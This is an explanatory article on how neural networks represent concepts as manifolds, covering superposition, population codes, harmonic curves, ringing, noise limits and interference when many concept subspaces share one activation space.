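# How neural networks use concept manifolds to fit many concepts into shared subspaces

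## What does it mean to store a concept as a direction or as a manifold?

A concept manifold is a curved set of activity patterns inside an artificial neural network, with one pattern for each value that a concept can take. The standard example is the months of the year, whose patterns lie around a loop in calendar order in several language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what trained networks compute by examining their internals, have found comparable shapes for years, colours, places and the orientation of curves in images. Networks seem to represent far more properties of their inputs than they have neurons, and part of the explanation may be that a concept with many values needs only a few dimensions of a space that many other concepts also use.

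### Activations, neurons and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each neuron in a layer outputs a number, its activation, and the activations for one input form a vector. A layer of three neurons might output (0.2, 0, 1.7) for a photograph, which is a point in three-dimensional space. The space of all such points is the layer's activation space. Each neuron is one coordinate, so the dimension of the space, d, equals the number of neurons (*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026). In large language models, d is often in the thousands.

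A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the colour red, a dog's snout, or text in French. The simplest scheme would give each feature its own neuron, and some networks come close to this in places. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites neurons in an image classifier that respond cleanly to curves, but notes that neurons with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models. The paper adopts a more general scheme, which gives each feature a direction in activation space.

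A direction is a fixed proportion among the activations. For example, to store a feature at strength 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) in a layer of two neurons, the network adds twice that vector, (1.2, 1.6), to whatever else the layer holds. To read the feature back, the next layer multiplies these two vectors coordinate by coordinate and sums the products: 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2. Early work on word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word, popularized this idea, because subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector near the one for "queen". A feature with its own neuron is the case where the direction runs along an axis.

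Spreading features over several neurons doesn't by itself save any dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features stored on two neurons, with the feature directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the two directions are still perpendicular, so each feature can be read exactly and the two features still take up two dimensions.

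### Superposition and interference

A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means representing more than d features in that space, so some of their directions are not perpendicular to each other.

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues showed small networks doing this. They trained each network to compress a list of feature values into a few dimensions and then recover it, with a ReLU at the output (a function that passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero). Some of the networks had two dimensions for five features. When the features were unequal in importance and active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were equally important and each was active on only 5% of inputs, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon.

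Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their overlap (the dot product of two unit vectors) is 0.31. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with an overlap of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the five readouts, going round the pentagon, are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The last four should be zero. Their nonzero values are interference, the contribution that other active features make to a given feature's readout. A ReLU removes the negative values. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU also removes the two readouts of 0.31, and a larger weight can restore feature 1's remaining 0.69 to 1. The trained networks did the same thing, using a slight negative bias and longer feature vectors to compensate. However, the subtraction would also erase a feature active at strength 0.3.

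This arrangement fails when two non-adjacent features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their vectors mostly cancel, and each has a readout of 0.19. Feature 2, which lies between them and is absent from the input, has a readout of 0.62. Two adjacent features are much less of a problem, because each raises the other's readout and together they push the readouts of the remaining three below zero.

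This is why superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is inactive on most inputs. If five independent features are each active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on about 2% of inputs. If each were active half the time, that figure would be 81%. Olah (2023) explains in *Distributed Representations* that features that combine freely need the whole volume of the space for their combinations, but features that rarely occur together leave some of that volume unused, so other features can be stored there.

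Researchers have not settled how much of this carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models, and they suspected that the tidy geometry was partly a product of the set-up. Four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and points out that neurons with several unrelated meanings do not establish it. The rotated pair of features above would produce such neurons without superposition. Shi and colleagues therefore use the term only when the directions overlap and some decoder can recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. A claim about capacity needs the second condition because many vectors can fit into a space without their features' values being recoverable.

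### From a direction to a manifold

A direction stores one number, the strength of a concept. This works well for "this text is in French" but poorly for the month of the year, because June is not a larger amount of anything than May. A network could give each month its own perpendicular direction, but that would use twelve dimensions and put every month equally far from every other, so the distances wouldn't reflect the order of the months.

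The alternative is to give the values of the concept different positions on one shape. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them. They then suppose that each value has its own point in activation space and that the point moves continuously as the value changes. Under those assumptions the set of points has the same topology as the concept:

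- An interval becomes a curve. The years from 1900 to 1999 have an order and two ends, and so does the curve.
- A cycle becomes a loop. December leads back to January.
- A concept with two variables becomes a sheet. Latitude and longitude vary separately, so the points for places spread over a surface.

Topology does not determine the exact shape. The curve may bend and the loop may buckle, and both happened in the language models that Modell and colleagues examined. The classical feature is a special case. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a ray, a half-line from the origin along which only the strength varies. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues call the word "manifold" partly convention and partly hope, because it has a strict definition in geometry and whether real activations satisfy that definition is an open problem.

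A manifold has an intrinsic dimension and an extrinsic dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. The extrinsic dimension is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains the manifold. A flat ring has intrinsic dimension one, since an angle locates any point on it, and extrinsic dimension two. A ring that rises and falls twice on the way round, like the rim of a saddle, can be described by the points (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ). One angle still locates any point on it, but no plane contains it, so its extrinsic dimension is three.

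*Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) describes a more extreme case in the brain, from recordings of mouse neurons that track which way the head points. The activity lay on a ring, with position on the ring giving the direction of the head, but the ring was twisted and its extrinsic dimension (which the paper calls "embedding dimension") was far larger than one. The paper suggests that the intrinsic dimension reflects what information a group of neurons carries and the extrinsic dimension reflects how the brain processes it. Neither dimension can be measured exactly from noisy recordings. Researchers commonly count the dimensions that account for a fixed share of the variance, often 80%, so the result depends on the share they choose.

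A manifold is also smaller than the subspace that contains it. If the months lie on a flat circle, the plane of that circle also contains its centre, which is the average of January and July but doesn't represent any month. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows how this difference can affect a network's output. A small network learned to predict the next video frame of a car in a valley, and its activations for the car's position formed a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the predicted car rolled smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the output became garbled on the way, and sometimes the car jumped to another place. Finding the right subspace is therefore not enough to find the manifold. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell,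 2026) treats these as separate problems, first finding the subspace and then the geometry within it.

### Population codes

Several neurons can together represent a value that none of them represents alone. Neuroscientists call this a population code and have worked with the idea for decades.

Their basic tool is the tuning curve, a plot of one neuron's activity against the value of some variable. A single tuning curve usually leaves the value ambiguous. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that a neuron that prefers one orientation may respond equally to two stimuli tilted away from it by the same angle on either side. Suppose a neuron's activity, relative to its resting level, follows cos θ for some direction θ. If its activity is 0.5, θ could be 60 or 300 degrees. A second neuron that follows sin θ has an activity of 0.87 in the first case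 and −0.87 in the second, so the two activities together determine θ, even though neither neuron is a detector for 60 degrees. As θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees, the point formed by the two activities traces a circle, which is about the smallest example of a concept manifold.

In a classic experiment on reaching, Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded single cells in a monkey's motor cortex as it moved a handle from a central light to one of eight lights around it. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* reports that about 75% of the cells active during the movements were broadly tuned to direction. Each fired most for its preferred direction and gradually less for directions further away, so a single cell gives only a rough idea of where the arm will go. To combine the cells' responses, one takes an arrow in each cell's preferred direction, scales it by that cell's response and adds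 up the arrows. The sum, called the population vector, gives the direction of the movement.

Tuning curves and manifolds are two descriptions of the same activity. Each tuning curve is one coordinate of the manifold, plotted against the value of the concept. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that narrow tuning curves produce a sharply bent manifold that spans more dimensions, although its intrinsic dimension stays at one. They also show that different sets of tuning curves can produce the same manifold up to a rotation, so the tuning curves of individual neurons are an unreliable guide to the geometry.

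A population code increases capacity only if its neurons also encode other variables. The motor cortex uses a great many cells to encode one variable with very few dimensions, which is why *Spaces in the Brain* calls the code highly redundant.

### What "linear" means

The word "linear" has caused a lot of confusion. Elhage and colleagues called a representation linear if its features correspond to directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) then reported that two language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, and its title sounded like a refutation of the idea that language models' representations are linear.

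Chris Olah, who co-wrote the toy-model paper, responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) with "What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?" He wrote that the old definition had combined two separate claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense: when two occur together, their vectors add, and when one becomes more intense, its vector gets longer without changing direction. Olah considered the second claim much deeper, and a circle of months can satisfy it. The vector for "June" can add to the vectors for everything else in the sentence, and it can grow or shrink without changing direction. Engels and colleagues came to agree. In a later version of their paper, they explained that their circles are linear in that a low-dimensional linear subspace contains them, and non-linear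 only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

The scaling rule restricts the shapes a manifold can take. If a longer vector means a more intense feature, two different values cannot lie on the same ray, because one would look like a less intense version of the other. Once any constant offset is removed, different values must therefore point in different directions.

Olah's account also explains why methods built around directions often work on concepts that are manifolds. The ray for a single value, such as June, is an ordinary direction that a researcher can test for or add. The manifold is a continuous family of these rays, none of which is more fundamental than the others. Whether a given set of directions counts as one manifold is partly an empirical question. Olah suggests testing whether the representation of "midnight on Tuesday" falls between those of Tuesday and Wednesday.

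Modell uses "superposition" more broadly, for any representation in which the vectors of several concepts add up, whether or not the concepts outnumber the dimensions. The more common sense, from Elhage and colleagues, also requires more features than dimensions.

### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows a trained network's features in advance. Researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations as sums of directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called atoms, and the training allows only a few of them to be active for any one input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so interpretable atoms don't prove superposition. Because each atom is a single direction, an SAE has to combine several atoms to represent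 a loop or a sheet.

### Two senses of packing

"Packing" can mean representing many values of one concept or fitting many concepts into one space, and the two are easy to confuse.

A network can pack together many values of one concept by placing them on a manifold of low extrinsic dimension. The twelve months take up two dimensions on a flat circle, but would take up twelve if each had its own perpendicular direction. All 365 dates of the year could fit on the same circle, about one degree apart. Noise limits this kind of packing, because it makes values indistinguishable when they are too close together.

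A network can pack many concepts into one activation space by giving each its own small subspace and letting the subspaces overlap. A space with d = 1,000 dimensions can fit 500 flat circles in mutually perpendicular planes. A 501st circle has to overlap some of the others, which puts the manifolds in superposition, meaning that their extrinsic dimensions add up to more than d. Interference between the overlapping concepts limits how many can be packed this way. A network that kept 100 concepts on 100 separate circles in the same space would pack many values of each concept into two dimensions, but the concepts would not share any dimensions with each other.

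## How can a few dimensions hold many values of one concept?

Twelve months fit easily on a circle, because neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart. A concept with more values needs finer distinctions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied one such concept, the number of characters since the last line break, in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku over a range of 150 values. If a network has to store 150 values using vectors no longer than 1, how far apart it can keep neighbouring values depends on how many dimensions it uses and on the shape the values form.

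### Separate directions, a line or a curve

The network could give every value its own perpendicular direction. Any two values would then be 1.41 apart and very easy to distinguish, but a single concept would take up 150 dimensions. As with the months, the distances also would not reflect the order of the values.

Gurnee and colleagues remark in a footnote that perpendicular directions would not be robust to noise in the network's estimate of a count. They don't say why, but a likely reason is that averaging perpendicular vectors works badly. If a network spreads its estimate evenly over the counts 40 to 44, the average of those five perpendicular unit vectors has a length of only 0.45 and overlaps equally with all five. If the counts lie along a smooth curve instead, the average of the five neighbouring points is almost exactly the point for 42.

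At the other extreme, the network could represent the count as a position along a single direction. If the positions run from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts are only 0.013 apart. Longer vectors would increase the spacing, but to put neighbours 0.09 apart on a ray from the origin, the network would need a vector of length 13 for the last count. Such a large range of lengths is a problem for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

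Transformers also normalise their activations, rescaling each vector to a standard length before using it, which makes a line even less suitable. All the points on a ray from the origin collapse into one. Points on a line that misses the origin stay distinct, but after rescaling they cover at most 180 degrees, however long the line was. For example, if the 150 points (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1), ..., (149, 1) are rescaled, the first two are 45 degrees apart and the last two are 0.003 degrees apart.

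A circle of radius 1 avoids both problems. All its points have the same length, so rescaling does nothing to them, and neighbours are 2.4 degrees apart, a distance of 0.042. Closing the circle makes the first and last values neighbours, which is wrong for a character count but keeps the arithmetic simple. To separate neighbours further without lengthening the vectors, the network needs a longer curve, which has to bend out of the plane into more dimensions.

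| Arrangement of 150 values | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Curve with three harmonics | 6 | 0.090 |
| Perpendicular directions | 150 | 1.41 |

### Adding harmonics

The curve in the third row goes round at three speeds at once. For a value at angle θ, its six coordinates are

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ) / √3.

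Each pair is a harmonic, and dividing by √3 gives the vector length 1. The intrinsic dimension is still one, because the angle θ determines all six coordinates.

The similarity of two points is their dot product. If two values are an angle δ apart, the first pair contributes cos θ cos(θ + δ) + sin θ sin(θ + δ), which equals cos δ. The other two pairs contribute cos 2δ and cos 3δ in the same way. The similarity is therefore the average of the three:

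similarity = (cos δ + cos 2δ + cos 3δ) / 3.

On a plain circle, two values separated by a small angle δ, in radians, have a similarity of cos δ, or about 1 − δ²/2. On the curve with three harmonics, their similarity is about 1 − (1 + 4 + 9)/3 × δ²/2, so it falls below 1 by 14/3 times as much. For neighbours 2.4 degrees apart, the similarity is 1 − 0.00088 on the circle and 1 − 0.0041 on the curve. The squared distance between two unit vectors is twice the amount by which their similarity falls below 1, so neighbours are √(14/3), or about 2.16, times as far apart on the curve. The whole curve is longer by the same factor, with a length of 13.6 compared with 6.3 for the circle.

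*Representation Learning* (2019) uses a formula of the same form to explain why the brain might use many neurons to represent a position on a two-dimensional map. Similarity falls as 1 − α|Δx|², where Δx is the change in position, and a larger α makes the code more robust to noise. In these terms, α is 1/2 for the circle and 7/3 for the curve with three harmonics.

Harmonics also make some computations easy. To add a fixed amount φ to any stored value, a network can rotate the first pair by φ, the second by 2φ and the third by 3φ. The same matrix does all three rotations for every value. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this kind of rotation to compare the current character count with the line width. By contrast, linear operations on a one-dimensional representation can only stretch and shift it, and the product of two stored counts doesn't directly indicate whether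 they are close.

### Ringing

The extra resolution has a price, which the same formula shows. On a plain circle, similarity falls steadily from 1 for identical values to −1 for opposite ones. With three harmonics it goes down and up again:

| Angle between two values | Similarity on the circle | Similarity with three harmonics |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0 |
| 75° | 0.26 | −0.44 |
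| 127° | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| 180° | −1 | −0.33 |

This pattern is called ringing. Each cosine averages to zero over a full turn, so a high peak near 0 degrees requires negative similarities elsewhere, and three waves are too few to spread them evenly. If the network reads out each value with a dot product, the readouts for distant values are therefore not zero, which is interference between values of the same concept rather than between different concepts.

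As long as only one value is present, the interference does little harm. The correct value still has the highest readout, a ReLU removes negative readouts, and the rebound at 127 degrees is tiny.

A network can also reduce the ringing by weakening the higher harmonics. If the squared lengths of the three pairs are in the ratio 3:2:1, similarity never falls below −0.33 and, from 90 degrees onwards, never rises above −0.23. But the gap between neighbours is then 3.3 times that of the plain circle instead of 4.7 times. Real networks also seem to weight their harmonics unequally. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) found second and third harmonics far above the noise level in the curve responses of the image classifier InceptionV1, with each harmonic weaker than the one before.

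### Two toy demonstrations

The three-harmonic curve is built from harmonics chosen in advance. Gurnee and colleagues gave two demonstrations in which harmonics, or something close to them, appear without anyone choosing them.

The first starts from an ideal pattern of similarities, in which 150 unit vectors form a ring and each is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all those further away. Such vectors exist in 150 dimensions. To squeeze them into five, the researchers wrote the pairwise similarities in a 150-by-150 matrix, computed its eigenvectors (the independent patterns of variation that make up the matrix) and kept only the five strongest. The resulting vectors showed ringing, and in a three-dimensional view the ring rippled up and down, like a more elaborate version of the saddle's rim.

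This happens because every row of this matrix is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves, so keeping only the top few approximates a narrow peak with a few slow waves. With five dimensions, the waves are a constant and the first two harmonics. If the ideal peak is very narrow, these all have nearly equal weight, and the similarity becomes (1 + 2 cos δ + 2 cos 2δ)/5. This is zero at 72 degrees, about −0.25 near 105 degrees and 0.2 at 180 degrees. The ideal pattern had no negative similarities, so the negative values come entirely from having too few dimensions.

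In the second demonstration, a physical simulation, the researchers placed 100 points on the unit sphere in six dimensions and numbered them in a loop. Each point attracted the six points before it and the six after it, and repelled all the others. Under these forces, the points settled into a winding closed curve. The similarities between its points showed ringing, with two ripples on either side of the peak. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions made the curve bend more and increased the ringing.

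In three dimensions, the points settled into a curve like the seam of a baseball. Engels, Modell and their colleagues had already seen this shape in language models' representations of colours, dates and years. The simulation sometimes gets stuck in a poor arrangement, especially in three dimensions, where a curve on a sphere easily crosses itself.

In the first demonstration, a single rotation moves every point to the next one, so the curve can slide along itself, which isn't true of a generic winding curve from the simulation. Claude 3.5 Haiku relies on this kind of rotation, so the first demonstration is the better model of what it does.

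### In what sense the ripples are optimal

Gurnee and colleagues call rippled representations optimal, but their two demonstrations support this only in narrow senses. In the first, the vectors' pairwise similarities are as close to the ideal pattern as five dimensions allow, measured by the sum of squared differences. In the second, the curve is a stable arrangement under forces that the researchers chose. Neither demonstration shows that the ripples minimise a network's errors on any task, or that training would produce them.

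Both demonstrations also require neighbouring values to be similar. Without that requirement, a network could separate 150 values much better in the same six dimensions by scattering them. The region within 30 degrees of any point on the unit sphere in six dimensions covers about 0.6% of the sphere. The regions around 149 points therefore cover less than 90% of it, even if none overlap, which always leaves room for a 150th point. This means all 150 values can be at least 30 degrees apart, whereas neighbours on the three-harmonic curve are only 5 degrees apart.

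Whether scattering is better depends on which errors matter. *Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective* (2012) compared random codes with codes in which neurons respond to overlapping ranges of stimuli. The overlapping codes were worse at correcting errors, but when they failed, the decoded stimulus tended to be similar to the correct one, unlike with random codes. The paper suggests a trade-off between correcting errors and reflecting how stimuli are related. Mistaking a character count of 42 for 43 rarely matters, while mistaking it for 142 almost always does. A curve therefore makes sense for character counts, but not for a set of arbitrary labels, such as 150 passwords.

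*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation, based on how often words occur near each other in text rather than on optimising for resolution. How often two months are mentioned near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. A table of these frequencies is therefore another matrix whose rows are shifted copies of each other, and its eigenvectors are waves. Simple word-embedding models learn the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so they place the months on a loop with harmonics.

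The theory also predicts how strong each harmonic is. If the frequency decays exponentially with the time between two months, the amplitude of the nth harmonic is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ measures how slowly the frequency decays. When the decay is slow, amplitude falls roughly as 1/n. With 1/n amplitudes, three harmonics make the gap between neighbours 2.2 times that of a plain circle, less than half the gain from equal amplitudes. Karkada and colleagues also proved that keeping more harmonics improves a linear readout of the value. If k dimensions are kept, the squared error falls at least as fast as 1/k for a concept with one coordinate, and at least as fast as 1/√k for a concept with two, such as position on a map.

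The predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, larger text-embedding models and a large language model. Deleting every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics did not destroy the loop of months, because many other words are seasonal ("ski" goes with December more than with August) and carry enough information to restore the order.

The two explanations predict very similar shapes, so we can't tell which is right from ripples alone. Both may be partly right. The theorems of Karkada and colleagues cover word embeddings, so they don't apply directly to the character counts that Gurnee and colleagues studied. For character counts, the similarity peaks also narrowed and the ringing grew stronger from one layer to the next, which looks more like a network refining an estimate than a fixed imprint of word statistics.

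### Two values at once

The saving in dimensions depends on only one value being present at a time, as has been the case so far. A circle can represent only one month at a time, while twelve perpendicular directions can represent any of the 4,096 combinations of months.

Suppose 0 degrees is at (1, 0) and 90 degrees is at (0, 1). If both are present, their vectors add up to (1, 1). A single value of 45 degrees at strength 1.41 gives the same vector, so the network cannot distinguish the two cases. If 0 and 180 degrees are both present, their vectors cancel to zero. The same ambiguity arises when a network is uncertain. Equal evidence for March and September, which are opposite each other on the circle of months, would give the same vector as no evidence.

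Adding a second harmonic of equal weight solves the second problem. Doubling 180 degrees gives a full turn, so 0 and 180 degrees have identical second-harmonic parts, which add up. The dot-product readouts are then correctly 1 at both 0 and 180 degrees and −1 halfway between them.

Adding the second harmonic only partly solves the first problem. When 0 and 90 degrees are both present, the first harmonic still points to 45 degrees and the second cancels. A single value has both harmonics at equal strength, so the missing second harmonic shows that more than one value is present. Given that there are two values, a decoder can recover both. But a plain dot-product readout still gives the wrong answer, because 45 degrees scores 0.71 while 0 and 90 degrees score only 0.5 each.

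With three harmonics, the readout at 45 degrees falls to zero and two separate peaks appear, but they are slightly misplaced, near −10 and 100 degrees. Two values less than about 70 degrees apart still merge into one peak.

More generally, K harmonics let a decoder recover up to K values at once if there is no noise. This follows from the shape of the convex hull, the smallest convex solid that contains the curve. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) found that, for rings built from harmonics, each face of the hull has at most D/2 points of the curve as its corners, where D is the number of dimensions. Mixing points that share a face gives a result that no other points can produce with the same total strength. Three harmonics take up six dimensions, so they allow three values at once, but four equally spaced values cancel completely.

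This matters more for some concepts than for others. A character has only one position in its line, so it can't have two character counts at once. But two orientations can occur together, as they do at every corner, where two edges meet. *Neural coding of multiple motion speeds in visual cortical area MT* notes that in natural scenes, several objects often fall within the area to which a single visual neuron responds, and that how neurons represent them together is still poorly understood.

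People make errors in such cases too. Gaudio and Huang (2012), in *Motion Noise Changes Directional Interaction between Transparently Moving Stimuli*, showed volunteers two overlapping patterns of dots moving in different directions. The volunteers saw the directions as further apart than they were, much like the displaced peaks above. As the researchers added noise to the motion, the error gradually reversed, and the directions seemed closer together than they really were. The resemblance is only suggestive, since the experiment measured what people saw, not the geometry of their neural activity.

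### How noise limits the number of values

Without noise, a circle could hold any number of values. Suppose every coordinate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a decoder picks the nearest stored point. If neighbours are 0.08 apart, or four standard deviations, the decoder confuses a value with a given neighbour about 2% of the time. A line from −1 to 1 then has room for 26 values, a circle for 78 and the three-harmonic curve for about 170, so of the three, only the curve can hold all 150 values.

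Making the curve longer helps only up to a point. *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes* (Kim, Fiete and Schwab, 2020) explains why. It describes the noise-free responses of a group of neurons as a curve through activation space and the noise as a ball around each point. Small noise moves the decoded value a little way along the curve, which the paper calls a local error. If the noise is large enough to reach another stretch of the curve, the decoded value may be completely wrong, which is called a threshold error. Lengthening the curve within a fixed volume reduces local errors but packs its stretches closer together, so threshold errors become more likely.

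The choice of harmonics shows the same trade-off. Replacing harmonics 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 5 and 25, again with equal weights, raises the distance between neighbours from 0.09 to 0.59. The curve still takes up six dimensions, and each vector on it still has a length of 1. But the fifth and twenty-fifth harmonics both repeat every 72 degrees, so values 30 places apart are only 0.68 from each other. Noise large enough to confuse 42 with 43 would confuse 42 with 72 nearly as often. With harmonics 1, 2 and 3, values 30 places apart are 1.7 from each other, and nearly all errors are small.

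*Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?* (Lenninger, Skoglund and colleagues, 2023) used simulated neurons to compare single-peaked tuning curves with ones that repeat several times across the range. Repeating curves can give very precise estimates, but if they all have the same period, values one period apart are indistinguishable. A population therefore needs at least two periods, and even then large errors remain until the decoder has collected enough spikes. In one simulation with 600 neurons, single-peaked curves had the smaller average error for about the first 30 milliseconds, and repeating curves were better after that. The paper suggests that this is why neurons in early visual areas, which have to respond quickly, mostly have single-peaked tuning curves.

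Kim and colleagues calculated the best tuning-curve width for N neurons with one peak each. Narrower curves lengthen the line, but if they are too narrow, hardly any neurons respond to a given value, and sometimes none fires, so the decoder has to guess. The best width shrinks as (ln N)/N, slightly more slowly than the 1/N obtained by counting only local errors. The mean squared error then falls as (ln N)/N², so doubling the number of neurons reduces it to little more than a quarter of its previous value. They checked this in simulations with up to 2,048 neurons.

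These exact rates depend on the random spiking of biological neurons, whereas an artificial network normally produces the same activations every time it gets the same input. Its noise comes partly from its own errors in estimating the value. Early in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the character count were typically off by about 5 characters. If values have to be four standard deviations apart, the network can reliably distinguish only seven or eight counts out of 150, so a curve can contain far more points than the network can tell apart. The rest of the noise comes from other concepts whose vectors have a component in the same few dimensions, and it grows as more of these concepts are active at once.

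## How can many concept manifolds share one activation space?

To process the sentence "It rained in Lyon on the second Tuesday of June 1987", a language model has to represent a place, a weekday, a month, a year, the weather and the fact that the text is in English, all at the same time. If these concepts have their own manifolds, the network has to combine points from several manifolds into one activation in a way that lets later layers separate them.

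### Activations as sums of points

The usual proposal is that the network simply adds the points. Bhalla and colleagues call this model an additive mixture of manifolds. If k manifolds are active for an input, the activation is

x = m₁ + m₂ + ... + mₖ,

where each term is a point on one of the active manifolds. A layer may have thousands of manifolds, but k is much smaller, and the inactive ones contribute nothing. For the sentence about Lyon, x would include a point on the loop of weekdays, a point on the loop of months and a point on the curve of years.

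If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to ordinary superposition, but the general model also allows manifolds with an extrinsic dimension greater than one. For example, 2,000 manifolds with an extrinsic dimension of three have a total extrinsic dimension of 6,000, so they would be heavily in superposition in a layer with d = 768.

Nobody has shown that real activations have this form. *Structuring Sparsity* calls it a hypothesized model, and Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that networks satisfy it. They use it because it is precise enough to prove results about. Modell, who assumes a similar sum, notes that the multi-dimensional case has had little study. The model would fail wherever the value of one concept changes the shape of another's manifold, for instance if the loop of months had a different shape in sentences about different years.

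Counting manifolds also requires a rule for what makes something a single manifold. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) presents an early version of the model, which treats a multi-dimensional feature as a unit only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. The circle of weekdays passes this test because its two coordinates constrain each other. Latitude and longitude would count as two features if they varied independently, even though together they form a sheet.

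### Two conditions on the active subspaces

*Structuring Sparsity* gives two conditions for the active manifolds to stay separable. The first is that their subspaces fit into the activation space without overlapping. If k manifolds are active and each spans b dimensions, k × b can be at most d, the dimension of the activation space. Inactive manifolds don't count towards this limit. The paper used three-dimensional blocks on a version of the image model DINOv3 with d = 768, so at most 256 such manifolds can be active at once without overlap. With the six-dimensional curves from the previous section, the limit would be 128.

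Beyond the limit, different pairs of concept values can add up to the same activation, and a decoder that receives only the sum cannot tell which pair produced it. In three-dimensional space, for example, any two planes through the origin share a line. Suppose one concept lies on the circle (cos θ, sin θ, 0) and another on the circle (0, cos φ, sin φ). The points at θ = 30° and φ = 120° add up to (0.87, 0, 0.87), and so do the points at θ = −30° and φ = 60°.

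Most pairs of values on these two circles do have a unique sum, because the sum's three coordinates depend on only two unknown angles. If the strengths of the concepts also vary, there are four unknowns, and many combinations of angles and strengths produce every sum. The limit k × b ≤ d is therefore strict for arbitrary points in the subspaces, but a nonlinear decoder can sometimes exceed it if it is given the manifolds' exact shapes.

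The second condition is that the active subspaces overlap little. Subspaces can be independent even when the angle between them is small. For example, two lines one degree apart are independent, but separating their contributions multiplies noise by a factor of up to about 57.

Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, introduced a measure of this overlap for problems such as analysing radio signals that occupy several frequency bands. The standard measure for single directions is coherence, the largest absolute dot product between any two unit vectors in the dictionary. The equivalent for subspaces is the largest dot product between unit vectors from any two different subspaces. If the axes within each block are perpendicular, block-coherence is this value divided by b. When b = 1, it is ordinary coherence.

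Block incoherence means that this number is small. Eldar and colleagues proved that if it is small enough, a simple algorithm recovers the active blocks and the points within them in at most k steps. At each step, the algorithm picks the block that best matches what is left of the signal.

### How much one concept leaks into another

Coherence describes the worst pair, but the average pair is easier to calculate and a better guide to typical interference. A contribution of length 1 that points in a random direction in a space with d = 768 has 768 squared coordinates that add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/768. If the axes are chosen to line up with a three-dimensional subspace, three of these coordinates lie within it, so the part of the contribution that leaks into the subspace has an expected squared length of 3/768. For a single direction, the expected squared length is 1/768.

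If several other concepts are active in independent random subspaces, their squared leakages add up, because the cross terms average to zero.

| Other concepts active | Squared leakage into a three-dimensional subspace | Squared leakage into a single direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 32 | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| 255 | 0.996 | 0.332 |

In the last row, 256 manifolds are active, the most that fit side by side. The leakage there is as strong as the signal, so in practice interference becomes a problem long before the dimensions run out.

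The harm from this leakage depends on what the network has to read. Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius 1 and 32 other concepts are active. The leakage along any one axis has a standard deviation of √0.042, or about 0.20, which typically shifts a month's apparent position by about 12 degrees. Since months are 30 degrees apart, a decoder that picks the nearest one would be wrong about 20% of the time. The error rate would fall to about 1% with only 8 other concepts active, or to 0.3% with 32 others in a layer of 4,096 dimensions.

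A manifold's extra dimensions are a bigger drawback when the network has to detect whether a concept is present at all. Suppose a manifold counts as active when the activation's projection onto its subspace is longer than 0.5. With 32 other concepts active and d = 768, leakage alone exceeds this threshold in 11% of inactive three-dimensional subspaces, compared with 1.4% of inactive directions. A layer with 2,000 inactive three-dimensional manifolds would therefore produce more than 200 false alarms. At d = 4,096, it would almost never produce any.

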